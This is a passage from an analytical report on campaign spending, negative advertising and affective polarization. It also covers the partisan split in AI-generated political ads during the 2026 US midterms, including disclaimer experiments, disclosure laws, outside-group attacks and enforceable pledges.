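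Balart and colleagues cite two earlier models in which polarization and spending can rise together, though campaigning does not affect turnout in either. In their 2022 model, polarization gives candidates more reason to spend, even if they care only about winning. In a 2023 model by Hirsch, parties that care about policy use spending to move closer to the extreme positions they prefer. The new model adds a prediction about turnout, but this depends heavily on the assumption that ideological voters never abstain. If widely separated platforms discourage moderates from voting, turnout could fall.

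Because ads can mobilize voters as well as persuade them, a small campaign can also backfire. If the rival is spending heavily, a few ads may bring impressionable voters to the polls without persuading them, and most of them vote for the rival. The party could then do better by not campaigning.

The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that parties choose their positions to save on advertising. Parties also have to satisfy activists, donors and primary voters, who may affect those positions much more than the price of persuasion does.

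### A spending threshold in House elections

Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025), in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, adapted a model that physicists use for magnets. In their version, each voter follows one of two campaigns but also tends to agree with friends and family. When the campaigns are weak, social ties outweigh them and people tend to vote alike whichever campaign they follow, but when both campaigns are strong, people vote with their own.

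The researchers call the difference between the two audiences "campaign polarization." If half of each campaign's followers support each candidate, the audiences do not differ and campaign polarization is zero. Yet the electorate is evenly split, which is as polarized as possible by the measure in *Polarization by Design*.

In the model, campaign polarization rises sharply once both sides spend more than a critical amount. Well above that level, the result depends almost entirely on how many people follow each campaign, and further spending by either side makes little difference.

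Korbel and colleagues fitted the model to 6,357 US House races from 1980 to 2020 with only a Democrat and a Republican running. They looked for the spending threshold and the "temperature," meaning voters' readiness to change their minds, that best predicted the winners. That threshold was about $1.83 million per campaign in 2020 dollars. The share of close districts where both campaigns spent more than this rose sharply in 2018 and 2020.

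The model's fit to election results is weak evidence of polarization. The model predicted winners only slightly better than the rule that the bigger spender wins, although the improvement was statistically significant. It did better by allowing some incumbents to win despite spending less. The data contain no measure of voters' attitudes, so the researchers inferred the polarized state from their formulas.

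In evenly balanced districts where the two campaigns had spent almost the same amount, 39% of races below the threshold ended with a margin under 10 points, compared with more than 70% above it. The model predicts this difference, but donors also give more to races they expect to be close, which could produce the same pattern.

The change at the threshold may not be dramatic either. At the fitted temperature, the model's formulas imply that if both campaigns in an evenly balanced district spend exactly the critical amount, 64% of each campaign's followers vote for its candidate. If both spend twice that amount, 76% do.

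Korbel and colleagues suggest that a party with more followers might spend enough to polarize voters and lock in its advantage, and that spending caps may be needed to prevent this. But the campaigns in their model have no goals and make no choices. A good fit could show how spending and results are related, but not why campaigns spent the money or what they would do if persuasion became cheaper. A threshold in dollars would also be a poor guide once campaigns had better tools, because if AI made each dollar twice as effective, they would reach the threshold at half the spending, about $0.9 million.

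### Do attacks make voters dislike the other party?

None of these three models distinguishes attacks from promotion. *Deepening the rift* (Martin and Nai, 2024) examines whether tone matters, using data from 17 elections in 16 countries between 2016 and 2019. It combines voters' ratings of the parties with experts' judgments of how negative each party's campaign was and which rival it attacked most. For each voter, it calculates the gap between their rating of their own party and their rating of each rival.

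The table shows how much wider the gap was, on average, when each factor was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same.

| Factor | Increase in the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Rival party's negative tone | 0.57 |
| Rival's attacks on the voter's party | 0.45 |
| Voter's party's attacks on the rival | 0.28 |
| Voter's own party's negative tone | 0.23 |
| Left–right distance between the parties | 0.46 |

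Dislike was about as closely related to a rival's tone as to its distance on policy. Of the four associations with tone and attacks, all but the one for the rival's general tone were stronger among people more attached to their party.

Martin and Nai acknowledge that their data cannot show whether attacks cause dislike or dislike causes attacks. They think the first is more likely, because a party has little reason to adapt its tone to the feelings of another party's supporters. That is reasonable, but something else could cause both. An abrasive leader, for example, might run a negative campaign and be unpopular for other reasons. The experts might also have judged unpopular parties more harshly, although the results held when Martin and Nai adjusted for the experts' ideology.

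Experiments avoid some of these problems. Nai and Maier had 1,081 Americans read a newspaper article about a fictional Republican candidate. In some versions he promoted his tax policy; in others he criticized his Democratic opponent's policy or character, sometimes calling him an "imbecile." On average, attacks raised affective polarization by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale compared with promotion, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Polarization was 0.21 points higher after character attacks than after policy attacks.

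Democrats, whose party was the target, were more polarized if they considered the article more negative. Nai and Maier conclude that attacks increase affective polarization indirectly, by seeming negative to the target's supporters. But they randomized only which article people read, so Democrats who already disliked Republicans may have been more likely to see the article as negative.

*Polarized Populists* reports that especially harsh attacks, which combined insults with populist language, increased affective polarization compared with positive messages. It adds little independent support, because it appears to analyze the same experiment.

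A 2017 experiment led by Richard Lau is closer to a contest between two negative campaigns. According to Martin and Nai, participants saw either positive ads from both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney or negative ads from both. The negative ads increased affective polarization when participants had many media sources to choose from.

Together, these studies make it plausible that attacks increase dislike, but a single message probably has a small effect. Repeated attacks could have a larger effect, although removing political ads from social media feeds in the 2020 experiment had no detectable effect on opinions of the candidates.

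### Does dislike lead to more attacks?

Nai and Maier argue that negative campaigning and polarization reinforce each other. One possible mechanism is that attacks make voters dislike the rival party, which makes them less likely to punish their own candidate for attacking. Candidates would then fear less backlash and attack more.

Supporters probably judge their own candidate's attacks leniently. *Love is blind* (Haselmayer, Hirsch and Jenny) found that German partisans considered their own party's attacks less negative than nonpartisans did. In Britain, *Personal attacks or policy debates?* (Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign leaflets that praised one candidate and criticized another. Personal attacks lowered people's opinion of the attacker, most of all among nonpartisans and supporters of other parties.

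Neither result shows that growing dislike makes supporters more lenient. Both studies compare partisans with other people, and someone can be loyal to one party without hating another. Researchers could test this directly by increasing dislike of the rival in a randomly chosen group, then measuring how that group reacts to an attack by its own side. If loyal supporters already forgive almost everything, more dislike could not reduce their backlash by much.

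Haselmayer and colleagues also found that partisans considered attacks on their own party less negative than nonpartisans did. This is some evidence against the idea that attacks increase polarization by seeming especially negative to the target's supporters.

If backlash did fall, candidates would have more reason to attack, as they do when targeting hides attacks from people who would object. But voters who dislike the attacker's party more may also be harder to win over. In the worked model of tone, the best attack share would stay the same if the votes gained from an attack fell by as much as the backlash did.

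Fear of backlash may not restrain campaigns much. American campaigns attack heavily even though, according to Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, attackers in the 2007 meta-analysis lost goodwill more consistently than their targets did.

Polarization could still encourage attacks in other ways. Nai and Maier suggest that candidates attack to please loyal supporters, and that conflict attracts news coverage. *Negative campaigning and affective polarization* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that polarization can be a structural cause of negative campaigning. Polarization and attacks could therefore reinforce each other even if the backlash against attacks doesn't weaken.

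A feedback loop would not necessarily make campaigns ever more negative. Suppose that whenever the attack share rises by 10 percentage points, the resulting dislike leads campaigns to add another 2 points. Those 2 points lead to another 0.4, and so on, for a total rise of 12.5 points. With this feedback, the attack-only tool in the worked model would raise the attack share from 50% to about 74%, instead of 69%. The share would keep climbing toward 100% only if each increase led to another at least as large.

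## Why one campaign may refrain from visible AI

Most of the models in the previous sections give both campaigns the same tools. In the 2026 midterms, Republicans ran most of the ads in which voters could see or hear AI, and Democrats largely avoided them. In the worked model, identical parties would not stay split like this, so either the parties differ in some way that affects the decision or the split is temporary.

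### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The best record of political ads that sponsors generated or enhanced with AI is a running list kept by the Wesleyan Media Project. Its staff found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for synthetic footage in the television, streaming and online ads they were already tracking (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The spending figures are estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact.

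| Count published or ending | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $20 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Republicans accounted for 88% of the October spending, higher than their share of the ads (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the election, the journalism institute Poynter put total spending at $187 million and the Republican share of the ads at 90% (cited in Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the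 2026 midterms*).

These sums are what sponsors paid to show the ads, about $620,000 per ad in the October count. They are a poor measure of how much AI contributed, since they can include the full spending on an ad with one synthetic shot of a handshake.

The project calls its list an undercount because its staff cannot always tell when an ad contains AI material. The missing ads may also differ from the ones it found, since journalists are more likely to report a fake video of an opponent than an AI-generated handshake. A party that used AI discreetly would therefore be underrepresented. Searching for disclaimers also turns up labeled ads more easily than unlabeled ones, so the true share with a disclaimer is probably below 27%. Part of the fall from 48% may reflect a better search, since the staff had only just begun checking ads themselves in May (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

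Republicans also bought more advertising overall, but not by enough to explain the gap. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts spending on Senate ads between September 28 and October 11 at $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats. Republicans' share of the two-party total was therefore 58%, far below their 88% share of spending on AI ads.

### The Texas Senate race

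The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in February that primary candidates in Texas were using AI to mock opponents and dramatize attacks, and PolitiFact found examples in both parties' primaries. In the general election, however, the Democrat, James Talarico, became a target. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a synthetic video of him reading his old posts, and a group called Citizens for Sanity published more synthetic videos in June.

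The Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, followed in September with an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon. The figure says God is non-binary and created six genders, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026).

Talarico answered with ads of his own. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one in which he walks through a warehouse of television sets playing the Republican ads and denies their claims. He adds that he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another ad accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centers and carried the words "Made by humans, not AI." Both ads attacked Paxton, so Talarico was still campaigning negatively without AI.

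James Talarico became the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988. Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, reported his vote share as 60% on election night, though later counting could change that figure.

Paxton's loss does not by itself show that the AI ads failed or backfired, because he had other problems. Radcliffe writes that Paxton's scandals troubled some moderate and college-educated Republicans, and that Talarico's religious language helped him with churchgoing voters whom Democrats usually struggle to reach. In *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, Cobler (2026) also describes Paxton's primary as bitter. Republicans did badly across the country, including in races where AI ads were not a major issue.

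A campaign cannot tell from the election result alone whether its AI ads helped or hurt. Suppose a Republican would have lost by 15 points without AI ads. He would lose by 12 if the ads improved his margin by 3 points and by 18 if they worsened it by 3, but nobody can observe the 15-point loss to compare it with the actual result.

Comparing many races would not by itself show whether AI attack ads win votes. Trailing candidates have more reason to attack, so Republican groups may have run the most AI attacks where their candidates were already in trouble. The ads would then be associated with heavy defeats even if they had won votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists thought they were still learning how to use AI in ads. That is a reasonable interpretation of a lost election, but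 showing that the ads did not sway voters would require randomly assigning people to see them or not.

### Kentucky and Argentina, where both sides used AI

The split between the parties did not extend to contests within them. In the May 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district, AI deepfake ads attacked both Representative Thomas Massie and his Trump-endorsed challenger, Ed Gallrein, according to a Louisville Public Media report that month. Gallrein won. Advertising in the race cost $33 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Outside groups paid for 77% of the ads in the two weeks around primary day.

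Rivals in a primary seek votes from the same people, who have the same views of AI, and can hire from the same pool of consultants. If differences in voters' views or available consultants kept Democrats from using visible AI in general elections, they should matter much less in primaries, and attackers on both sides should use it. The Kentucky primary fits that prediction, though it is only one race. The result doesn't show whether the ads worked, because both sides used them and one had to lose.

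Argentina's 2023 presidential election shows that rivals from different parties can both use visible AI. Sergio Massa, the economy minister, ran against Javier Milei, a libertarian outsider. Massa's campaign used AI to make heroic posters of him and a fake video of Milei describing a market in human organs. Milei shared an AI image of Massa as a communist leader. Milei won the runoff by about 11 points while annual inflation was above 140%, so the economy is a much simpler explanation for the result than either side's images.

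The two candidates appealed to very different voters, yet neither seems to have expected to lose much support by using AI. Having different supporters is therefore not enough to make one campaign avoid visible AI while the other uses it. The two groups of supporters must also react differently to AI, or the campaigns must differ in some other way.

### What would have to differ between the parties

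In the worked model, the attack tool was worth 0.39 to a campaign whether or not its rival had it. If using the tool has a downside of 0.2 for Republicans and 0.5 for Democrats, Republicans adopt it and Democrats don't. Democrats then trail by 0.39, but adopting the tool to catch up would set them back 0.5. This split can last as long as the downside stays below 0.39 for one party and above it for the other.

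Supporters' dislike of AI may be one reason for the difference. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favorably to AI ads because leaders such as Trump had supported building AI infrastructure. If so, Democratic candidates would risk more backlash from their own voters.

Polling suggests that this difference is smaller than the gap in advertising. In a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area. Views on fake videos can differ little by party. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 1,568 likely voters, and 95% called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. If 45% of the sample were Republicans, 89% of them would still have objected even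 if everyone who didn't object was a Republican.

Ridout could still be right if Democrats act on their disapproval and Republicans don't. Nobody appears to have compared how much support each party's candidates lose for running the same AI ad.

Production cost is a less likely explanation, because AI saves money for both parties and so gives Democrats a reason to adopt it. Julie Sweet of the AAPC told NOTUS that AI could help a small campaign that needs many digital ads but doesn't have a $200,000 production budget.

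Democrats also don't seem to lack skills or investment. Schneier on Security reports that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund with a strong focus on AI, had invested $50 million since 2017, while Startup Caucus, a Republican counterpart, had announced one investment since 2022, worth $50,000. Staff attitudes may be a bigger obstacle. In April, Axios found many Democratic operatives wary of privacy risks and worried about their jobs, and the Democratic National Committee had restricted its staff's use of AI. The people who run a campaign face these risks themselves, which can delay adoption even when AI would win the candidate votes.

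Republican and Democratic consultants also differ slightly in their professional ethics. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a survey of consultants in which only 20% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats considered it ethical to make a whole ad with AI without telling the public.

The parties may have disagreed about what works. Strategists told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that the AI ads appeared to be effective. Democratic strategists told Shuham that worries about the cost of living, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any advantage from synthetic video. In the worked model, if both parties faced a cost of 0.2 but Republicans expected a gain of 0.39 and Democrats expected 0.1, only Republicans would adopt visible AI.

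A split caused by the parties' different beliefs should end sooner than one caused by differences between their voters, because in the first case one party is wrong and could find out. But election results are poor evidence, as the Texas race shows, so the mistaken party could take several elections to notice.

A campaign may also win votes by contrasting itself with a rival that uses AI, as Talarico's "Made by humans" label suggests. This effect alone cannot keep two identical parties split, with one using AI and the other refraining, because every vote the label wins for one side worsens the other's margin and so reduces the other's reason to adopt AI. But once a candidate has run on not using AI, adopting it would look hypocritical. Only the side that has made refusal part of its message faces this problem, which could keep it from catching up.

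### Whether the split is temporary

Campaigns often adopt new tools at different speeds, and Democrats may simply have been slower to start using AI. If they had been catching up during 2026, their share of AI ads should have risen. Wesleyan's percentages imply that it fell, because Democrats went from about 6 AI ads in May to 26 by mid-October, while Republicans went from about 23 to 178.

The spending figures show the same pattern. Between the September and October counts, the total grew by about $57 million, and Republicans accounted for roughly $54 million of it. (Some of this may be earlier spending on ads that the staff had only just identified.)

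The few Democratic ads were not all attacks. In the primary for Illinois's 2nd congressional district, Jesse Jackson Jr. ran an endorsement by former congressman Bobby Rush, whose voice had been damaged by cancer. The Daily Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* reports that Rush began in his natural voice before a digitally altered one took over. Jackson lost, but the ad shows that a campaign can use visible AI without faking an opponent. A National Democratic Training Committee course, taken by more than 1,000 people, also advises against fake videos of opponents but teaches campaigns to use AI in other ways.

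Democratic campaigns were already using AI out of public view. About 200, from school board to federal races, used CampSight, a tool that monitors what chatbots tell voters about candidates and suggests how to improve the answers. Its advice includes publishing full policy proposals on the campaign's website for chatbots to find. Jordan Haines, whose group Run for Something helps operate the tool, told Shuham that chatbots' answers were influencing both how candidates described their policies and what positions they took.

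The Democratic fundraising firm Authentic used AI to draft appeals as soon as news broke. It had also tested emails on simulated donors, but gave up after the simulations produced stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color."

The Democratic-aligned side also used the AI texting assistant in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. In their detection study, Gueorguieva and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in AI text and images, and a significant rise in both between 2023 and 2025. The 2026 record therefore shows the parties much closer to equal in their use of AI for work that voters can't easily identify as AI, although Republican consultants still reported using AI more often.

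This pattern fits a fear of backlash better than a lack of skill, because a party that couldn't use AI well would lag in every use of it, not mainly in the ones voters can see. If fear of backlash is the reason, the gap between the parties in visible AI ads will last until voters stop minding. But Democrats could also have started with the easiest tasks and left synthetic video until later, and one election cycle isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

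### How voters judge a campaign that uses AI

Backlash can deter a party from using AI only if voters' disapproval hurts the party. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's two-country experiment, conducted in February and March 2026, measured part of that harm. Participants named an issue that mattered to them and then read about a campaign on the opposing side that planned to contact people. The experiment randomly varied whether the contact came from a human or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

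The table shows how answers changed when the contact came from a chatbot instead of a human, averaged over the two aims. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom to choose | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
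| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Every difference was statistically significant except those for willingness. People would be as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human, so a campaign that judges a chatbot by its response rate would not see that more of them thought worse of the campaign.

Openly trying to persuade also made people's view of the organization more negative, by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.40 in Britain. In Britain, using a chatbot did less additional damage when the campaign was already trying to persuade, and in the United States there was no significant interaction, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the two penalties to make each other worse. Automating may therefore do less harm to a campaign that voters already see as pushy.

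The experiment also helps assess Ridout's explanation. Among Americans, each extra point of worry about AI, on a seven-point scale, increased the damage to the organization's reputation by 0.13 points. If Democrats' supporters were a full point more worried than Republicans', the damage would be about a quarter larger than average. That difference alone seems too small to explain why a party had 12% of the ads instead of 81%.

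But the figures can't be converted into votes. Participants only imagined being contacted, knew about the AI from the start, and were judging a campaign they disagreed with. They might be more sympathetic to their own side. The study also concerned chatbots, and people could react differently to a comic video.

Voters can disapprove of a tactic without abandoning the party that uses it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that Americans saw deceptive uses of AI as breaking the rules of fair campaigning, yet did not rate the party responsible significantly lower. Their support for stricter regulation of AI rose instead. If elections work the same way, a campaign that uses a deepfake keeps any benefit, while the anger it causes is directed at AI developers and politics in general.

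### What a disclaimer costs the sponsor

A campaign may avoid visible AI because disclaimers can hurt the candidate who runs the ad. In an experiment by Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University, more than 1,000 people watched ads by fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer. Participants found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried one, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. In attack ads, the label hurt the attacker more than the target, whom participants rated as more trustworthy.

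As in the invented town of Castelgufo, participants knew nothing about the candidates beyond the ads, so a label gave them one of their few reasons to prefer one candidate over the other. In a real race, party loyalty would probably shrink the label's effect.

An industry study suggests that an AI label makes viewers more skeptical of an ad even when the ad contains no AI material. The foundation of the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association, tested disclaimers of different sizes and wordings on realistic ads, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in this finding because disclaimer laws restrict their work, but it agrees with the university study. The AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* adds that voters sometimes don't see the label at all.

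Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy arguments labeled as written by either an AI or a human. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. Older people, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label.

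A reader can distrust the author of an argument and still find the argument convincing, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Candidates need voters to trust them as people, so an AI label could hurt a candidate's ad more than a ballot measure campaign's leaflet.

Disclosing AI use doesn't seem to earn much credit. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure reduced trust in whoever made it, whether it was voluntary or compulsory. In the New York University study, participants from both parties wanted disclaimers whenever an ad used AI, even for something innocuous, but they punished campaigns that included them.

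Suppose an AI ad gains 1,000 more votes than a human-made one, and labeling it as AI would lose 600 of them. Without a label, there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes the ad, which would lose the campaign 3,000 votes. Labeling the ad leaves a gain of 400 votes, while hiding the AI leaves an expected gain of 1,000 − 300 = 700. The campaign does better by hiding it unless the chance of exposure is above 20%.

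If voters became more hostile to labeled ads and the label lost a campaign 1,200 votes, a campaign that always labeled its ads would stop using AI. A campaign willing to hide its use of AI would still expect to gain 700 votes. A stronger reaction to labels can therefore lead honest campaigns to give up AI before dishonest ones do.

### How disclosure laws change the incentives

State laws can make it riskier for a campaign to hide its use of AI. Solender counted four states that prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. No federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political ads, although Democrats told Axios they wanted to require disclosure if they won control of Congress (*An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, 2026).

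A disclosure law applies to both parties but hurts the one that uses more visible AI more. In the example, a law that every campaign obeyed would cut the AI user's advantage from 1,000 votes to 400 and reduce what the other side could gain by catching up. The abstaining party could therefore find the split easier to accept. If the label lost a campaign more than 1,000 votes, neither side would use AI in that way. This gives Democrats a partisan reason to support disclosure, in addition to any concern about deception.

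An AI label gave voters in Michigan more information than voters in Georgia had, but it did not deter an attack ad. In Michigan, the group Front Line Action ran an ad with AI-generated scenes of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that had messages such as "Death to America." The ad disclosed its use of AI in both text and speech. In Georgia, where the law doesn't require disclosure, the Senate Leadership Fund showed a synthetic Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments without disclosing that the footage was synthetic.

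A campaign can also comply with a labeling rule and still avoid most of the backlash by making its label nearly invisible. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told KEYT that he missed the small "AI GENERATED" text in the Republican committee's Talarico video when he first watched it. Brennen told Michigan Public (2026) that he wasn't sure AI-specific laws made much difference, partly because voters typically don't notice disclaimers.

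Voters also learn little from a missing label when compliance is poor. Suppose 10% of all ads use AI and 27% of those carry a disclaimer. An ad without a disclaimer then has a 7.5% chance of containing AI, hardly less than 10%. The unraveling that makes candidates reveal popular positions can't work here, because voters have little reason to treat silence as an admission. Talarico's "Made by humans" label was an attempt to solve this problem by marking content made without AI, but voters have to take such a claim on trust.

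Enforcement is difficult because regulators have to judge what an ad means, often within days. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by the Republican candidate for governor that allegedly lacked a required label. Axios reported that he called the ad satire. Many state laws treat clear satire more leniently, which gives attackers a reason to make their ads slightly absurd. A 2019 Texas law prohibits publishing certain deceptive deepfake videos only within 30 days of an election, so it doesn't cover an ad that runs only in September.

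To deter campaigns, penalties also have to be large relative to what campaigns spend. A $10,000 fine would be less than 2% of what sponsors spent on average to show each AI ad in Wesleyan's October count, so a sponsor could treat it as a small increase in the price of advertising. Removing the ad quickly would hurt more, because the sponsor would also lose the votes the ad might have won. But a mistaken removal just before an election would silence lawful criticism.

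The wording of a law also matters. If it requires the same disclaimer for a fake speech and a synthetic sunset, viewers would be as suspicious of the harmless ad as of the deceptive one, and campaigns would have less reason to choose harmless uses of AI. A label stating that the events shown never happened would target deception more precisely. *Unspectacular Feed* reviews research on social media in which labels that warned of harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation than labels that only identified AI.

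### Attacks by outside groups

Outside groups can run AI attacks at less risk to the candidate they support, because voters who dislike such an ad may blame a group they have never heard of or may not know which candidate it supports. Outside groups were already far more negative than candidates in 2024, and they sponsored the Ossoff and El-Sayed ads in 2026.

Suppose an attack ad gains a candidate 1,000 votes but loses 600 to backlash if the candidate signs it, and only 200 if an outside group does. Having the group run the ad doubles the candidate's net gain from 400 votes to 800. If an AI disclosure law adds 500 votes to the backlash against whoever signs the ad, a candidate who signs it would have a net loss of 100 votes. If a group signs it, most of the extra backlash might fall on the group instead of the candidate, so the law could shift AI attacks to outside groups without reducing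 the number of attacks.

Texas had the conditions for this. From September 8 to 27, sponsors spent more than $112 million on ads in the Senate race, 82.5% of it from outside groups, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Paxton spent almost nothing himself apart from about $800,000 coordinated with his party. Yet his campaign published the Bible ad under its own name, so avoiding blame was not always a priority.

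Outside groups also complicate the Democratic strategy. A candidate can promise not to use AI, but federal law bars candidates from coordinating with outside groups on their independent spending, so a supportive group might use it anyway. Voters who noticed could accuse the candidate of hypocrisy even though the candidate had no say in the decision.

### Why a pledge needs a penalty

Candidates could promise not to use AI against each other. In the worked example, where the attack tool costs each side 0.2, both would prefer keeping this promise to both using the tool, but either could gain 0.19 by breaking it while the other kept it. A promise with no penalty for breaking it therefore doesn't change either side's best reply.

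A penalty has to cost more than the violation gains, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it:

chance of detection × penalty > 0.19

A penalty above 0.19 is enough to deter a breach if detection is certain, but it has to exceed 0.76 if only one breach in four is detected. A pledge against fake videos of an opponent is much easier to enforce than one against AI drafting or testing, because the opponent can see the video.

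Voters could punish a candidate who breaks a public promise, but the evidence that parties lose little support for deceptive AI suggests that voters may not do so reliably. A financial penalty is more dependable. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group ran an ad helping one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity of the other's choice. Outside groups largely stayed off television, since an ad meant to help a candidate would also have cost that candidate money. The two candidates kept attacking each other in their own ads, which the agreement allowed.

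The same design could cover AI attacks, but only if both parties wanted it, and in 2026 they might not have. If Democrats' costs are so high that they would avoid fake videos anyway, Republicans would gain nothing in return for giving up their own. In the example with costs of 0.2 and 0.5, signing would reduce Republicans' net gain from 0.19 to 0. Democrats would have to offer something else, such as a limit on spending, or convince Republicans that they were ready to start making fake videos themselves.
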